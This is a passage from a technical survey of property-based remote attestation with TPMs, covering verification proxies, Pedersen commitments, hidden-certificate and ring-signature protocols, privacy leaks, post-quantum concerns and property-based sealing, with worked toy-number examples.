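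Neither prototype used security hardware, because the group had none. The chain of signatures began with the operating system, so an owner who controlled the operating system could have forged the results. Haldar and colleagues expected no difficulty connecting the design to a real chip. They worried more about the shortage of useful program analyses. Researchers had mostly designed such analyses to protect a computer from code it downloads, whereas a server has to check whether a remote program follows an application's rules.

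They also had no language for stating a request, so the policy was whatever the checking code did. This is also a problem for privacy, because code that can examine a program closely enough to judge its behaviour can probably also identify it, and only the security policy on the owner's machine limits what the checking code may do.

### IBM's verification proxy

Poritz and colleagues kept ordinary configuration attestation but put an intermediary, the *verification proxy*, between the two parties. Here, property certificates can come from a manufacturer, an evaluation authority or even a company that approves its own software. When the bank checks a customer's computer, the exchange runs as follows:

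1. The bank sends the proxy a random 160-bit nonce, the public key that identifies the customer's TPM, and its *trust policy*, which lists the parties whose statements about software it accepts.
2. The proxy forwards the nonce and the key to the customer's computer, which continues only if it trusts this proxy.
3. The computer obtains a quote from its TPM and sends it to the proxy with the log, over a confidential channel.
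4. The proxy checks the quote and reconstructs the configuration, with the help of signed directories that match hashes to products.
5. The proxy looks up property certificates for what it has found, using only certifiers in the bank's trust policy, and derives a list of properties.
6. The proxy signs the bank's original request together with this list and sends them to the bank, which checks that the signature belongs to a proxy it trusts.

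The bank never sees the quote. The proxy can use a different nonce in step 2, because only the proxy has to judge whether the quote is fresh. It should vouch for a property only if the machine measures all its software up to the applications, since an unmeasured program could undermine any property on the list.

In this version the bank does not say which properties it needs, and receives every property that its chosen certifiers support, which is more than it needs. A long enough list could narrow down the configuration considerably. Poritz and colleagues mention an alternative in which the bank also sends its requirements and gets back only a yes or no. This protects the customer better, but companies are often reluctant to reveal their requirements. Poritz and colleagues left the negotiation as an open problem.

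A customer may want to refuse a bank whose trust policy names a single software vendor, since any positive answer would reveal whose software she runs. But in the basic protocol the proxy doesn't forward the policy to her machine, so the proxy would have to refuse on her behalf. It would also have to watch for a bank that names one vendor per request and notes which request succeeds. This is much less of a problem with a certifier that evaluates many vendors' products, because its name reveals little about which of them the customer uses.

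The customer has to trust the proxy to keep the configuration secret, and the bank has to trust it to report honestly. Coker and colleagues argue for this partial trust on each side because it reconciles the verifier's wish for complete information with the owner's wish to disclose little. The people who maintain the proxy can also become experts in the weaknesses of particular systems, which few verifiers could do themselves. The proxy might be a dedicated machine, or a company's firewall that attests for the employees' computers behind it.

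The proxy can also run on the customer's own computer. A microkernel, a very small operating-system kernel, divides the machine into compartments and gives each a virtual TPM. The customer's usual system runs in one compartment and the proxy in another. The bank checks the hash of the proxy's compartment and learns nothing about the customer's system, so the configuration never leaves the machine. But both parties have to rely on the microkernel to keep the compartments apart.

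*Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft, divides the work in a similar way. It defines a common format in which an intermediary reports its conclusions. (The IETF calls the intermediary the verifier and the bank the relying party.) The intermediary turns detailed evidence into a small number of claims, each a single number in one of four tiers: affirming, warning, contraindicated or none. The bank's policy can then be as simple as requiring every claim to be affirming, whichever company made the hardware. The bank still has to decide which intermediary to believe about which claims, and may need several intermediaries.

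The draft solves the problem of scale but does not provide the privacy that was a goal of the 2004 papers. For confidential virtual machines and enclaves, it lists the identity of the software build as mandatory, so the bank can get both the simple verdict and the configuration.

### Where the check takes place

Sadeghi and Stüble considered several places to compare a configuration with its certificate, including the TPM itself. The chip would receive the property, the certificate, the certifier's public key and a nonce. It would check that the certificate matched its own registers and then sign the property and the nonce, so the verifier would never see the certificate.

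Another option used *group signatures*, which let any member of a group sign on the group's behalf without revealing which member signed. Here the group's members are the configurations that have the property. The certifier gives the machine a private signing key and seals it to the machine's configuration, so the key is available only while that configuration is running. The bank checks the signature with the group's public key and learns only that it came from some approved configuration. But group signatures normally let a designated party find out which member signed, and that party could tell the bank.

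The third option needed no change to the chip. A program called the *trusted attestation service* would run on the customer's machine and do the comparison there, much like IBM's proxy in its own compartment. The certifier first checks the machine by ordinary configuration attestation and certifies a signing key for the service. From then on, the bank sends the service the property it wants, the certifiers it accepts and a nonce. The service signs the nonce if it holds a suitable certificate. This tells the bank about that one property without revealing the whole list.

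This service is only as secure as the operating system it runs on. Sadeghi and Stüble considered the ordinary systems of the time "definitely inappropriate", because an administrator could bypass any protection and a single bug could give an attacker control. They proposed a small security kernel instead. Even with that kernel, someone with access to the hardware could eavesdrop on the memory bus, which is easier than eavesdropping inside a TPM.

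Their remaining proposals replace the trusted service with a cryptographic proof that the machine holds a valid certificate, which the proof does not reveal. The table compares these options with IBM's proxy.

| Where the check happens | The verifier must trust | The prover must trust | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed TPM | TPM, certifier | TPM, certifier | A more complex and expensive chip |
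| Group signatures | TPM, certifier | TPM, certifier, whoever can identify the signer | The certifier must issue a key for each configuration |
| Trusted attestation service | TPM, certifier, the service and its operating system | The same | Needs a small, secure kernel |
| Proof of a hidden certificate | TPM, certifier | TPM, certifier, the software that makes the proof | More complicated cryptography |
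| IBM's proxy | TPM, certifiers, product directories, proxy | TPM, proxy | The proxy sees the whole configuration |

In every case the owner also has to trust her own software not to send the configuration to the bank directly, because no cryptography can prevent that.

### Relying on the certifier

The verifier has to trust a certifier in every row of the table. The most serious objection to property attestation is that it only moves the problem, because the bank now has to judge the certifiers instead of the configurations. Chen and colleagues acknowledged in 2006 that both sides have to trust the certifier fully, even though such organisations are usually liable only for intentional misconduct, not for weaknesses they failed to notice. An overlooked bug is surely more likely than misconduct, and the bank would bear the loss.

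The 2008 protocol was partly a reply to this objection. It needs no certifier, because the two parties draw up the list of acceptable configurations themselves. This suits two organisations with capable security staff who want to communicate privately. A bank's customer cannot assess 59,049 configurations, and Chen and colleagues accept that many parties will still have to rely on someone else. They argue that no single authority has to serve everyone, since each side can choose its own adviser. This does more to address the worry about one powerful certifier than the worry that certifiers make mistakes.

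Nagarajan and Varadharajan, in *Modelling Dynamic Trust with Property Based Attestation in Trusted Platforms*, start from the observation that trust in a certifier varies. A verifier may doubt a certifier's honesty or its competence, and may believe it about one kind of property but not another. They propose keeping a record of how past claims turned out and converting it into an *opinion* with three parts, belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. If the bank has relied on a claim twenty times, and the property held sixteen times, failed once and left the bank unsure three times, its opinion is

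(b, d, u) = (16/20, 1/20, 3/20) = (0.80, 0.05, 0.15)

The method combines opinions about two properties by multiplying the beliefs. If the bank needs ten properties to hold and has a belief of 0.95 in each, its belief in all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Even when every certificate is good, the bank can be far from certain that all the properties hold.

Keeping an accurate record is difficult because the bank has to learn whether the property actually held, and it will rarely find out that a customer's computer failed to isolate its programs. When it does, it has to decide whether the certifier made a mistake or the machine changed after its measurement. Nagarajan and Varadharajan assign the blame according to past experience. If the verifier fully distrusts the certifier and fully trusts the measurement, the failure may count against the certifier. But if the verifier fully trusts the certifier,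 the rules never record a failure against the certifier once there is past experience to use. A certifier with a perfect reputation would therefore keep it however often its certified properties failed, which defeats the purpose of recording past performance.

### Certified parts and the whole machine

A careful and honest certifier that examines components separately can still miss problems that arise only when two components run together. Suppose it certifies a password manager that keeps passwords only in memory, and a crash reporter that sends a copy of memory to its developer when something fails. Each program does what its certificate states, but together they can send the customer's passwords to the crash reporter's developer.

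A hash can match the certificate while the property fails. This can happen when secure parts are combined, and Nagarajan and Varadharajan point out that computer scientists have spent almost three decades trying to establish when secure parts make a secure whole. It can also happen when the certifier's test machine differs from the customer's in ways that affect the property.

Certifying whole configurations avoids much of this, because the certifier examines the parts together. Sadeghi and Stüble's certificates and those in the 2006 protocol work this way. But a laptop with ten components, each in three possible versions, could need 59,049 certificates, compared with 30 if each component version were certified separately. IBM's design allows certificates for components or whole configurations, so the certifier must choose between incomplete evidence and an impractical amount of work.

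One way to reduce the testing is to limit how many components can affect the property. Alexander, Guttman and colleagues (2026) argue that attestation in current use covers only a few components, so a clever attacker can manipulate the result. They propose collecting evidence in layers, each about successive components of the system, and structuring the system so that only a limited set of components can affect the outcome. If the bank's property depended on three of the laptop's ten components, a certifier could test every pair of versions in 27 tests instead of 405. It would also need separate evidence that the other seven can't interfere with those three.

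## Proving the property without showing the configuration

A property certificate names the configuration it covers, so a customer who shows her certificate to the bank reveals what she runs. IBM's proxy and the trusted attestation service avoid this by putting a trusted program between the certificate and the bank. Two protocols, from 2006 and 2008, use cryptography instead. The TPM signs a disguised version of the configuration, and the customer's other software, which the bank has no reason to trust, proves that the disguised configuration has the property.

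### Committing to a configuration

The bank must be unable to see through the disguise, and the customer's software must be unable to pretend later that it concealed some other configuration. A plain hash doesn't work, because a bank that accepts 59,049 configurations can hash each of them and look for a match. Both protocols use a *Pedersen commitment*, which mixes in a random number r:

C = g^cs · h^r mod P

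Here cs is the configuration, treated as a number, P is a large prime, and "mod P" means the remainder after dividing by P. The numbers g and h generate the same group of Q numbers, where Q is also prime, so the powers of each run through all Q numbers before repeating. *Opening* the commitment means revealing cs and r so that anyone can recompute C.

In practice P has hundreds of digits. With P = 23, Q = 11, g = 2 and h = 3, the whole group fits in a table:

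| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^x mod 23 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 9 | 18 | 13 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 1 |
| 3^x mod 23 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 2 | 6 | 18 | 8 | 1 |

Both rows return to 1 at x = 11, so adding or subtracting 11 in an exponent changes nothing.

Suppose the customer's configuration is 5 and the TPM picks r = 4. Then, working modulo 23, C = 2⁵ · 3⁴ = 9 · 12 = 16. The bank sees only the 16. Configuration 3 with r = 7 also gives 16, since 8 · 2 = 16, and so does configuration 8 with r = 5, since 3 · 13 = 39 = 16. Every possible configuration has exactly one r that gives 16. Because the TPM chose r at random, the bank can't use the 16 to tell which configuration is more likely, even with unlimited computing power. Cryptographers call such a commitment perfectly hiding.

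The same fact looks alarming from the bank's side, because it means that other openings always exist. What protects the bank is that the customer's software can't find one. Suppose it had two openings of the same C, one with cs and r and the other with cs′ and r′. It could then calculate

x = (cs − cs′) / (r′ − r) mod Q

and this x is the *discrete logarithm* of h, the exponent for which g^x = h. Nobody has a feasible way to compute discrete logarithms in a large, well-chosen group on an ordinary computer, so nobody can feasibly find a second opening either.

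This protection fails in the toy group because anyone can see from the table that 3 = 2⁸, so x = 8. A machine with configuration 6, which the bank would reject, might get the commitment 2⁶ · 3⁴ = 18 · 12 = 9 mod 23. Knowing x, its software could work out that r = 3 opens the same commitment to configuration 3, since 2³ · 3³ = 8 · 4 = 9 mod 23.

So the customer's software must not know x. The bank may know it, since the hiding doesn't depend on x being secret, so one solution is to let the bank choose g and h. The customer's machine should then check that h generates the group. If the bank supplied h = 1, C would be g^cs, and the bank could match it against its list.

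### A certificate that stays hidden

In 2006 Chen and colleagues turned Sadeghi and Stüble's idea of a hidden certificate into a complete protocol. For each configuration cs that has a property (encoded as a number, ps), the certifier publishes a certificate of three numbers A, e and v that satisfy

Z = A^e · R₀^cs · R₁^ps · S^v mod n

The certifier's public key consists of n, R₀, R₁, S and Z. To issue a certificate, the certifier picks a random prime e and a random v, and solves the equation for A. This means taking an e-th root mod n, which is easy for someone who knows the two prime factors of n and apparently infeasible for anyone else.

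A small example uses n = 77, R₀ = 4, R₁ = 9, S = 16 and Z = 25. To certify that configuration 5 has property 2, the certifier picks e = 7 and v = 3, and needs an A such that A⁷ · 4⁵ · 9² · 16³ = 25 mod 77. The last three factors multiply to 71 mod 77, and 25 divided by 71 is 60 mod 77, so A must be a seventh root of 60. The certifier uses the factorization 77 = 7 · 11 to find A = 4. In the real protocol, n has 2,048 bits.

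Once the certifier has published its certificates it can go offline. When the bank wants to check the customer's computer, the exchange runs as follows. (The *host* is everything in the computer apart from the TPM.)

1. The bank sends a nonce.
2. The TPM picks r, computes the commitment C to the configuration in its registers, and signs C together with the nonce.
3. The TPM gives C, r and the signature to the host.
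4. The host disguises the certificate for its configuration and proves that the certificate and C contain the same cs.
5. The bank checks the TPM's signature and the host's proof.

The host has to disguise the certificate because the bank could look up the original among the published ones. It picks a random w and replaces A with A · S^w and v with v − e·w. The extra factors cancel, so the equation still holds. With w = 2, the example's A changes from 4 to 23 and its v from 3 to −11, and the right-hand side still comes to 25. The host sends the bank only the new A. It keeps e, the new v, cs and r secret, and proves in zero knowledge that it knows values for them that satisfy both the certificate equation and C = g^cs · h^r.

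The proof has to guarantee that cs is the same in both equations, or a machine could commit to one configuration and use the certificate for another. To do this, the host first picks a long random number ρ and uses it in place of cs in both equations, with random stand-ins for the other secrets too. It hashes the results with the bank's nonce and the other public values to get a number c, the *challenge*. Then it sends

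s = ρ + c · cs

and a similar answer for each of the other secrets. The random ρ is long enough to mask cs, so s discloses practically nothing about it. The bank puts the same s into its checks of both equations. If the host had used two different configurations, it would need two different values of s, and it can't prepare for the challenge in advance because the hash depends on what it has already computed.

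The certificates are public, so holding one proves nothing about a machine. The TPM's signature on the commitment C ties the certificate to this computer. If the host could make the commitment itself, it could commit to a certified configuration that it isn't running.

Chen and colleagues prove the protocol secure by comparing it with an imaginary one in which a perfectly honest party handles everything. No feasible attacker can achieve more against the real protocol than against the imaginary one. The proof needs three assumptions:

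- Discrete logarithms are infeasible to compute in the group that g and h generate.
- Nobody who lacks the factors of n can take a number Z and find *any* A and e greater than 1 with A^e = Z mod n. This is the *strong RSA assumption*. It is stronger than the ordinary RSA assumption because the attacker may choose e.
- The hash function behaves like a *random oracle*, which returns a truly random answer to each new input.

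No real hash function is a random oracle, so such a proof is strong evidence rather than a guarantee. The theorem also assumes that the TPM is honest and that the certifier is right about the configuration.

### Proving that a configuration is not on the revoked list

A certificate still satisfies the equation after someone finds a bug in the configuration it certifies. The certifier can publish a list of revoked configurations, or the bank and the customer can agree on one. The host then has to prove that its hidden configuration is not on the list.

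For each revoked configuration cs_j, the host sends the bank

D_j = g^((cs_j − cs) · β) mod P

where β is a random number that the host keeps secret. If the host's configuration is cs_j, the exponent is zero and D_j equals 1. Otherwise D_j is some other number. The host proves in zero knowledge that it used the cs inside C, and the bank accepts if no D_j equals 1. A host that finds its own configuration on the list should stop before it sends anything, since the position of the 1 would tell the bank exactly which revoked configuration it has.

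This check, as printed in the 2006 paper, is flawed because the host uses the same β for every entry on the list. In the toy group, with configuration 5, revoked configurations 1 and 9, and β = 6, the host sends D₁ = 2⁻²⁴ = 6 and D₂ = 2²⁴ = 4. Dividing D₁ by D₂ cancels the unknown cs and leaves g^(−8β), so the bank can work out that g^β = 18. It can then calculate D₁ for each configuration it considers possible, which gives 12 for configuration 3, 6 for configuration 5 and 4 for configuration 8. Since the host sent 6, the bank learns that the configuration is 5.

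This works just as well with full-sized numbers, because the bank doesn't have to compute a discrete logarithm. It needs only two revoked entries and a list of candidates, which it is likely to have. Using a fresh β for each entry and adjusting the proof to match would prevent the leak.

### A ring signature instead of a certifier

The 2008 protocol by Chen and colleagues replaces the certificates with the agreed list of acceptable configurations. The TPM again signs the commitment C together with the bank's nonce, and the host must prove that the configuration inside C is on the list without revealing which entry it is.

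It does this with a *ring signature*, which shows that the signer holds the private key for one of several public keys, without revealing which one. Unlike a group signature, a ring signature has no manager who can identify the signer.

The protocol turns each configuration on the list into a public key. For every cs_j, the host and the bank both calculate

y_j = C / g^(cs_j) mod P

If cs_j is the true configuration, the division removes g^cs from the commitment and leaves y_j = h^r. The host has r, so it can use r as the private key. For every other entry, some power of g remains, and the host could find the private key only if it had the discrete logarithm of h.

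Let the agreed list be {3, 5, 8}, with configuration 5, r = 4 and C = 16 as before. The three public keys are

- y₁ = 16/8 = 2, for configuration 3
- y₂ = 16/9 = 12, for configuration 5
- y₃ = 16/3 = 13, for configuration 8

where dividing by 9 means finding the number that gives 16 when multiplied by 9 (12 · 9 = 108, which leaves 16). The middle key is indeed 3⁴ = 12. The host now signs:

1. It picks a random α = 7, and invents challenges c₁ = 3 and c₃ = 5 for the two keys whose private keys it lacks.
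2. It computes z = h^α · y₁^c₁ · y₃^c₃ = 3⁷ · 2³ · 13⁵ = 2 · 8 · 4 = 64, or 18 mod 23.
3. It hashes z together with the public keys and the bank's nonce. Assume that the hash is 9.
4. The three challenges must add up to the hash, so c₂ = 9 − 3 − 5 = 1.
5. It computes s = α − c₂ · r = 7 − 1 · 4 = 3, and sends s, c₁, c₂ and c₃.

The bank calculates h^s · y₁^c₁ · y₂^c₂ · y₃^c₃ = 3³ · 2³ · 12 · 13⁵ = 4 · 8 · 12 · 4 = 1,536, which also leaves a remainder of 18. It hashes this 18 with the same public keys and nonce, gets 9 again, and confirms that 3 + 1 + 5 = 9.

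The host can invent every challenge except one. The remaining challenge depends on the hash, which the host can't know until it has fixed z, and the host needs a private key to answer it. But no one can tell from the finished signature which challenge was calculated and which were invented. A machine with configuration 3 and r = 7 would have sent the same four numbers if it had drawn α = 2 and invented the challenges 1 and 5. A machine with configuration 8 and r = 5 would also have sent them if it had drawn α = 6 and invented the challenges 3 and 1.

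Chen and colleagues prove two theorems about this protocol. One limits the probability that a machine whose configuration is not on the list can pass, which is at most

q²/2^ℓ + ε(TPM) + ε(ring) + ε(dlog)

The first term covers replayed answers, which work only if the bank repeats a nonce. In this term, q is the number of runs and ℓ is the nonce length in bits. With 160-bit nonces and a billion runs, the term is about one in 10³⁰. The other terms are the probabilities that an attacker forges the TPM's signature, forges a ring signature or computes the discrete logarithm of h. This theorem also relies on a random oracle, because the ring signature does.

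The other theorem shows that a single run doesn't help the bank guess which entry on the list is the true one, even if the bank has unlimited computing power. So privacy doesn't depend on discrete logarithms being hard, although the bank's protection against cheating does.

### What the proofs cost

In either protocol the TPM generates a random number, computes C and makes one signature. An ordinary quote also requires a signature, so the extra work is small. Chen and colleagues also considered letting the TPM search the list itself and sign a yes-or-no answer. They rejected this because the chip has so little memory that the host would have to feed it a long list in pieces.

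The 2006 proof stays the same size however many configurations are acceptable, because it concerns a single certificate. With the paper's parameters, it is roughly 1.3 kilobytes, including the TPM's signature. The 2008 proof grows with the list of acceptable configurations, but it is smaller than the 2006 proof for lists of up to about forty entries. Shorter ring signatures existed in 2008, some of constant size, but they needed public keys of a different form that the host could not easily derive from a commitment. The 2008 paper left a shorter proof as an open problem.

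More seriously, no TPM could run either protocol. The chips of the time could generate random numbers, do the arithmetic and sign, but the TCG had specified no command to commit to the configuration in the registers and sign the result. Chen and colleagues noted that a firmware change would be enough. But users can't program a TPM's firmware, so the change was up to the TCG and the manufacturers.

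The 2008 paper's parameters are also obsolete. It suggests a 1,024-bit P, which is now too short to be safe, and 160-bit configurations because the TPMs of the time used SHA-1. The paper points out that replacing SHA-1 with SHA-256 is straightforward, but Q then has to grow as well, because g^Q = 1 and two configurations that differ by a multiple of Q would otherwise have identical commitments. With 256-bit numbers throughout, the proof for 59,049 configurations grows from 1.2 to about 1.9 megabytes.

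### What the list gives away

The privacy theorem for the 2008 protocol covers only one run with one list, so it offers no protection against a bank that changes the list between runs. Suppose the customer's machine passes with the list {3, 5, 8}, and the next week the bank asks for a proof with {2, 5, 9}. If the machine passes again, the bank learns that its configuration is 5, the only entry on both lists, even though each proof worked correctly. If the machine fails, the bank learns that its configuration is either 3 or 8.

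Chen and colleagues don't specify the privacy policy that should prevent this. Under a sensible one, the machine would keep a record of which configurations the bank can't yet rule out. Before each run, it would work out which configurations would remain if it passed and which would remain if it failed, and refuse if either set was too small. It should apply this rule without looking at its own configuration, because otherwise a refusal would give the bank a clue.

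Such a record doesn't help if two banks, each with its own list, compare results. To make that comparison, the banks have to know that they examined the same machine. An anonymous TPM signature, such as DAA provides, can keep them from finding out, so hiding the configuration depends in practice on hiding the machine's identity too.

The theorem also measures the bank's success against a random guess, as if every entry were equally common, but some will be more common than others. If a list has a thousand entries but 70% of customers run the newest version of one popular system, the bank can guess that version and be right 70% of the time. In *On privacy of property-based remote attestation*, Li, He and colleagues (2009) similarly conclude, in general terms, that attesting to properties does not by itself keep a configuration private, and that the protection depends on how the scheme works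 and what a hostile verifier can do.

### Schemes that work with existing chips

The missing TPM command became less of an obstacle as general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs improved. In *Towards a Privacy-preserving Attestation for Virtualized Networks*, Arfaoui, Jacques and colleagues leave the TPM unchanged. They consider a telecoms operator that rents out virtual machines and doesn't want its tenants to know how it has configured the hypervisor. The TPM produces an ordinary quote, which would reveal the configuration, so the operator's machine keeps the quote secret and sends a *zk-SNARK*, a short zero-knowledge proof that can cover almost any computation. It proves that the machine holds a quote with a valid TPM signature and that the configuration in the quote is on a public list.

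On a laptop, with a list of 128 configurations, attesting this way took 2.40 seconds, compared with 0.94 seconds for an ordinary attestation. Checking the proof took 25 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 milliseconds for an ordinary attestation. The machine can also answer many tenants with one quote, and the total time stayed close to 2.5 seconds as the number of tenants rose from 100 to 500. A tenant who guesses the configuration still has a 1 in 128 chance of being right.

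Proofs of this type require someone to generate public parameters beforehand, and anyone who keeps the secret numbers used to generate them can forge proofs. In this implementation, a list of a different length also requires new parameters.

A zero-knowledge proof can also be much shorter than the list if it uses a *Merkle tree*. The tree hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash represents the whole list. To show that an entry belongs to the list, the prover needs only one hash from each level, or 16 for a list of 59,049. A zero-knowledge proof can confirm that the entry and these hashes produce the list's single hash, without disclosing the entry. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) suggests this method for a different property, that a confidential virtual machine runs in an approved company's data centre. The certificates that would normally prove this often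 also disclose the region and zone. The paper does not build the proof, and identifies persuading cloud companies to publish the lists as the likely main difficulty.

Much simpler methods are possible in a network under one administrator. *BLINDTRUST* (Debes, Giannetsos and Krontiris, 2021) uses a feature of newer TPMs that lets a key work only while the registers hold values that a named party has approved. The administrator's server approves a configuration for each machine. To check a machine, its neighbour sends a nonce, which the TPM signs only if the measurements match the approved ones. The neighbour therefore needs only the machine's public key and has no list of configurations to narrow down. The scheme uses no commitments or zero-knowledge proofs. However, the administrator knows every configuration, so the scheme is suitable within a company but wouldn't help a bank's customer.

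### Software that nobody outside may inspect

The 2006 and 2008 protocols hide which of several known configurations a machine runs. Imamura (2026) points out in *Attestable Audit* that either the certifier or the two parties themselves must still inspect those configurations, and that the vendor of secret software may not let them. A property certificate also proves only that the certifier signed it, not that the certifier looked at the code.

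Imamura replaces the certifier with two public programs that run in TEEs. The first compiles the vendor's secret source code and signs a statement that source code with a certain hash produces a program with a certain measurement. The second runs security checks on the same source code and signs a statement that links the code's hash to the results. The verifier confirms that both statements contain the same hash and that the prover's quote contains the measurement from the first statement. A prototype of the second program ran Bandit, a tool that looks for security faults in Python code, inside an SGX enclave.

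A zk-SNARK could in principle prove the same thing without trusting any hardware. Imamura considers this impractical because the resources such a proof requires grow with the computation it covers, and compiling a program or testing it at length takes far more computation than checking one signature.

The two approaches protect different information. In Imamura's design, the verifier receives an ordinary measurement, so it learns which build each machine runs but not what the build contains. This protects the vendor's code but does little for a customer who wants to hide which software she runs. The vendor can also run many checks and show only the favorable results, so a verifier should specify in advance which checks it requires.

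### Weaker assumptions and quantum computers

In *An efficient property-based authentication scheme in the standard model*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2019) offer a security proof that doesn't rely on a random oracle, but their scheme is less private. To check whether a configuration has been revoked, the bank has to send the commitment to the certifier. The certifier knows a secret number p for which h^p = 1, so it can raise the commitment to the power p, which removes the random part, and look up the configuration in its database. It therefore learns the configuration of every machine that the bank checks, whereas in the 2006 protocol the certifier could stay offline.

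Quantum computers are a larger threat to these protocols. An attacker with a sufficiently powerful one could factor n and compute discrete logarithms, and could then issue false certificates in the 2006 protocol and open commitments to any configuration they chose in the 2008 one.

A future quantum computer could not extract the configuration from attestations that a bank has already recorded under the 2008 protocol, because the commitment and the ring signature conceal it even from an attacker with unlimited computing power. The 2006 revocation check lacks this protection, even with a fresh β for each entry. In that check, the host sends F = f^r, where f is another generator of the group. A quantum computer could recover r from F, remove h^r from the commitment and match what is left against a list of configurations.

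The TPM's own signature is the easiest part to replace. According to Trusted Computing Group's *New spec implements PQC measures to mitigate quantum attacks* (2026), the latest TPM specification supports attestation keys for ML-DSA, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. This protects the signature on a quote or a commitment, but a forger who can compute discrete logarithms can still let the TPM sign an honest commitment to a bad configuration and then open it as a commitment to a good one.

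Replacing the rest is harder, judging by the related problem of hiding which machine is attesting. Designs for that problem usually build on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, because some lattice problems appear hard even for quantum computers. Chen, El Kassem and colleagues reduced a quantum-resistant DAA signature to about 2 megabytes in *A Framework for Efficient Lattice based DAA*, at least a hundred times smaller than earlier ones. Chen, Hough and El Kassem later described most such designs as purely theoretical, and those with worked-out parameters as far from practical.

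*Lattice EPID with Efficient Revocation*, by Jeudy and Sanders, contains the closest match to the 2006 revocation check. EPID is an anonymous signature scheme like DAA and is already present in billions of chips. Its signer has to prove that its key differs from every key used to make a list of revoked signatures, much as the host in the 2006 protocol proves that its configuration differs from every revoked one. Jeudy and Sanders aim to make that proof efficient with lattices, but it hides the signer's key, while a quantum-resistant property attestation would have to hide the configuration.

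## Keeping a property attestation valid in use

A property attestation describes a machine at one moment, but the machine keeps changing. Suppose a certifier has confirmed that the operating system on a customer's laptop keeps programs isolated, and the bank has accepted a proof of this. Over the next few years, the laptop will restart hundreds of times and install many updates. Someone may find a flaw in a component that the certifier approved, or break into the laptop while it is running. An update can make the laptop fail the bank's check even though it still keeps programs isolated. The laptop can also pass the check when it doesn't isolate them, because of an undiscovered flaw or a break-in.

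### Recording a property at start-up

Ordinary measured boot leaves a different register value for every version of the kernel. Kühn, Selhorst and Stüble (2007), in *Realizing property-based attestation and sealing with commonly available hard- and software*, avoid this by changing what the boot loader records. The boot loader checks that a certifier has signed the kernel's hash, and then extends the register with the certifier's public key instead of the hash:

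new value = H(old value, certifier's public key)

All kernels approved by the same certifier now leave the same value. If the certifier keeps a separate key for each property, the value stands for the property, and the bank needs only one reference value however many kernels qualify.

This works with an unmodified TPM, because the chip accepts whatever measurement the software sends. The TCG's specification does not prohibit it either. The specification assigns particular registers to the firmware and the boot loader, but it does not cover what happens after the boot loader takes over, as the developer who blogs as mjg59 (2017) points out.

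The TPM can't verify that the boot loader checked the signature, so the bank still has to recognise the hashes of the boot loader and the firmware, and an update to either still changes the registers. The boot loader must also hash the same copy of the kernel that it runs. An early modification that added measurement to GRUB, a common Linux boot loader, read the kernel file once to hash it and again to start it. An attacker who controlled the disk or the network could supply a genuine kernel for the first read and an altered one for the second.

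If the kernel has no valid signature, the failure shows at once, because the register holds a value that the bank doesn't recognise and the TPM won't release data sealed to the usual value. But the bank can't tell whether someone has tampered with the kernel or the certifier hasn't examined the new version yet.

Nexus, an operating system Sirer and colleagues presented in 2011, establishes properties after start-up instead. The boot loader hashes the whole kernel as usual, and the TPM creates a key that works only when its registers hold the resulting values. The kernel uses this key to sign claims it sends outside the machine. With such a claim, a customer can show a film company that her player can't copy a film to the disk or the network, without revealing the player's hash.

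A verifier has to trust about 20,000 lines of Nexus code, not counting optional parts. Checking a logical proof of fewer than fifteen steps took less than a millisecond, and every proof the group wrote for its applications was that short. Verifying a signed claim took about a thousand times as long as accepting a claim directly from the kernel, so Nexus avoids signatures inside the machine. On a test web server, checking permissions reduced throughput by at most 6%.

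### Installing an update without losing sealed data

The boot loader that records the certifier's key still works after a kernel patch, as long as the certifier has signed the patch. Nexus, by contrast, seals its saved state to the exact kernel that first took control of the TPM, which blocks a malicious kernel but would also block a patched one.

Most of the public argument over trusted computing was about attestation, although Bechtold (2005), in *Property-based Sealing*, notes that Anderson, and to some extent Schoen, had also repeatedly criticised sealing. Sadeghi and Stüble had proposed that a key sealed to configuration S₀ may move to an updated configuration S₁ only if the owner presents a certificate that S₁ has the same properties as S₀. Kühn, Kursawe and colleagues, in *Secure Data Management in Trusted Computing*, worked out how a machine could apply this rule.

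With existing chips, a trusted program called an update manager can re-seal the data before it installs the patch. It has to calculate the register values that the new software will produce, so it needs the new files in advance. It also has to recover if the power fails halfway through. The manager can re-seal only data that the current configuration can open. This is awkward on a laptop with two operating systems, because a new BIOS changes the registers for both, but a manager running under one system can't open the data sealed to the other.

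To get round this, Kühn, Kursawe and colleagues proposed a new TPM command, TPM_UpdateSeal. An update authority signs a certificate that two configurations, S₀ and S₁, have the same security properties. Given this certificate and some sealed data, the chip would proceed as follows:

1. It checks the authority's signature.
2. It checks that this is the authority named when the TPM created the sealing key.
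3. It checks that the data is sealed to S₀.
4. It seals the data to S₁ and returns it.

The chip doesn't check its own registers, so the command works whichever system is running. Naming the authority in advance stops the owner from finding a more lenient one later. It also lets a film company see, before it seals anything, who can approve updates.

The same command makes *property-based sealing* possible. A random number S* represents the property, and the film company seals its film to S* as if S* were an ordinary configuration. No real machine has S* in its registers, so nobody can open the film directly. For each configuration S₁ that has the property, the authority certifies the pair (S*, S₁), and the TPM uses this certificate to convert the film into a form that a machine in configuration S₁ can open. The owner keeps the copy sealed to S* and converts it again after each update. She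 could open the same film under Linux and under Windows if both had certificates, and the film company wouldn't learn which she used.

Kühn, Kursawe and colleagues add that the authority could certify each release once instead of certifying pairs of releases. This saves less work than the number of pairs suggests. Ten releases make 45 pairs, but the owner can apply certificates one after another, so nine certificates linking each release to the next would be enough. The larger benefit is that the film company can name the property it wants without first choosing an approved configuration as a starting point.

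All of this assumes a small security kernel that rarely changes. In Windows or Linux, a faulty driver can break the isolation between programs, so the authority would have to examine driver updates too. The proposal also covers replacing the laptop. An authority certifies that the new chip is as secure as the old one, and the old chip encrypts its root key for the new one. After that, the old chip can only output that encrypted key again or erase itself, so the owner never has two working copies.

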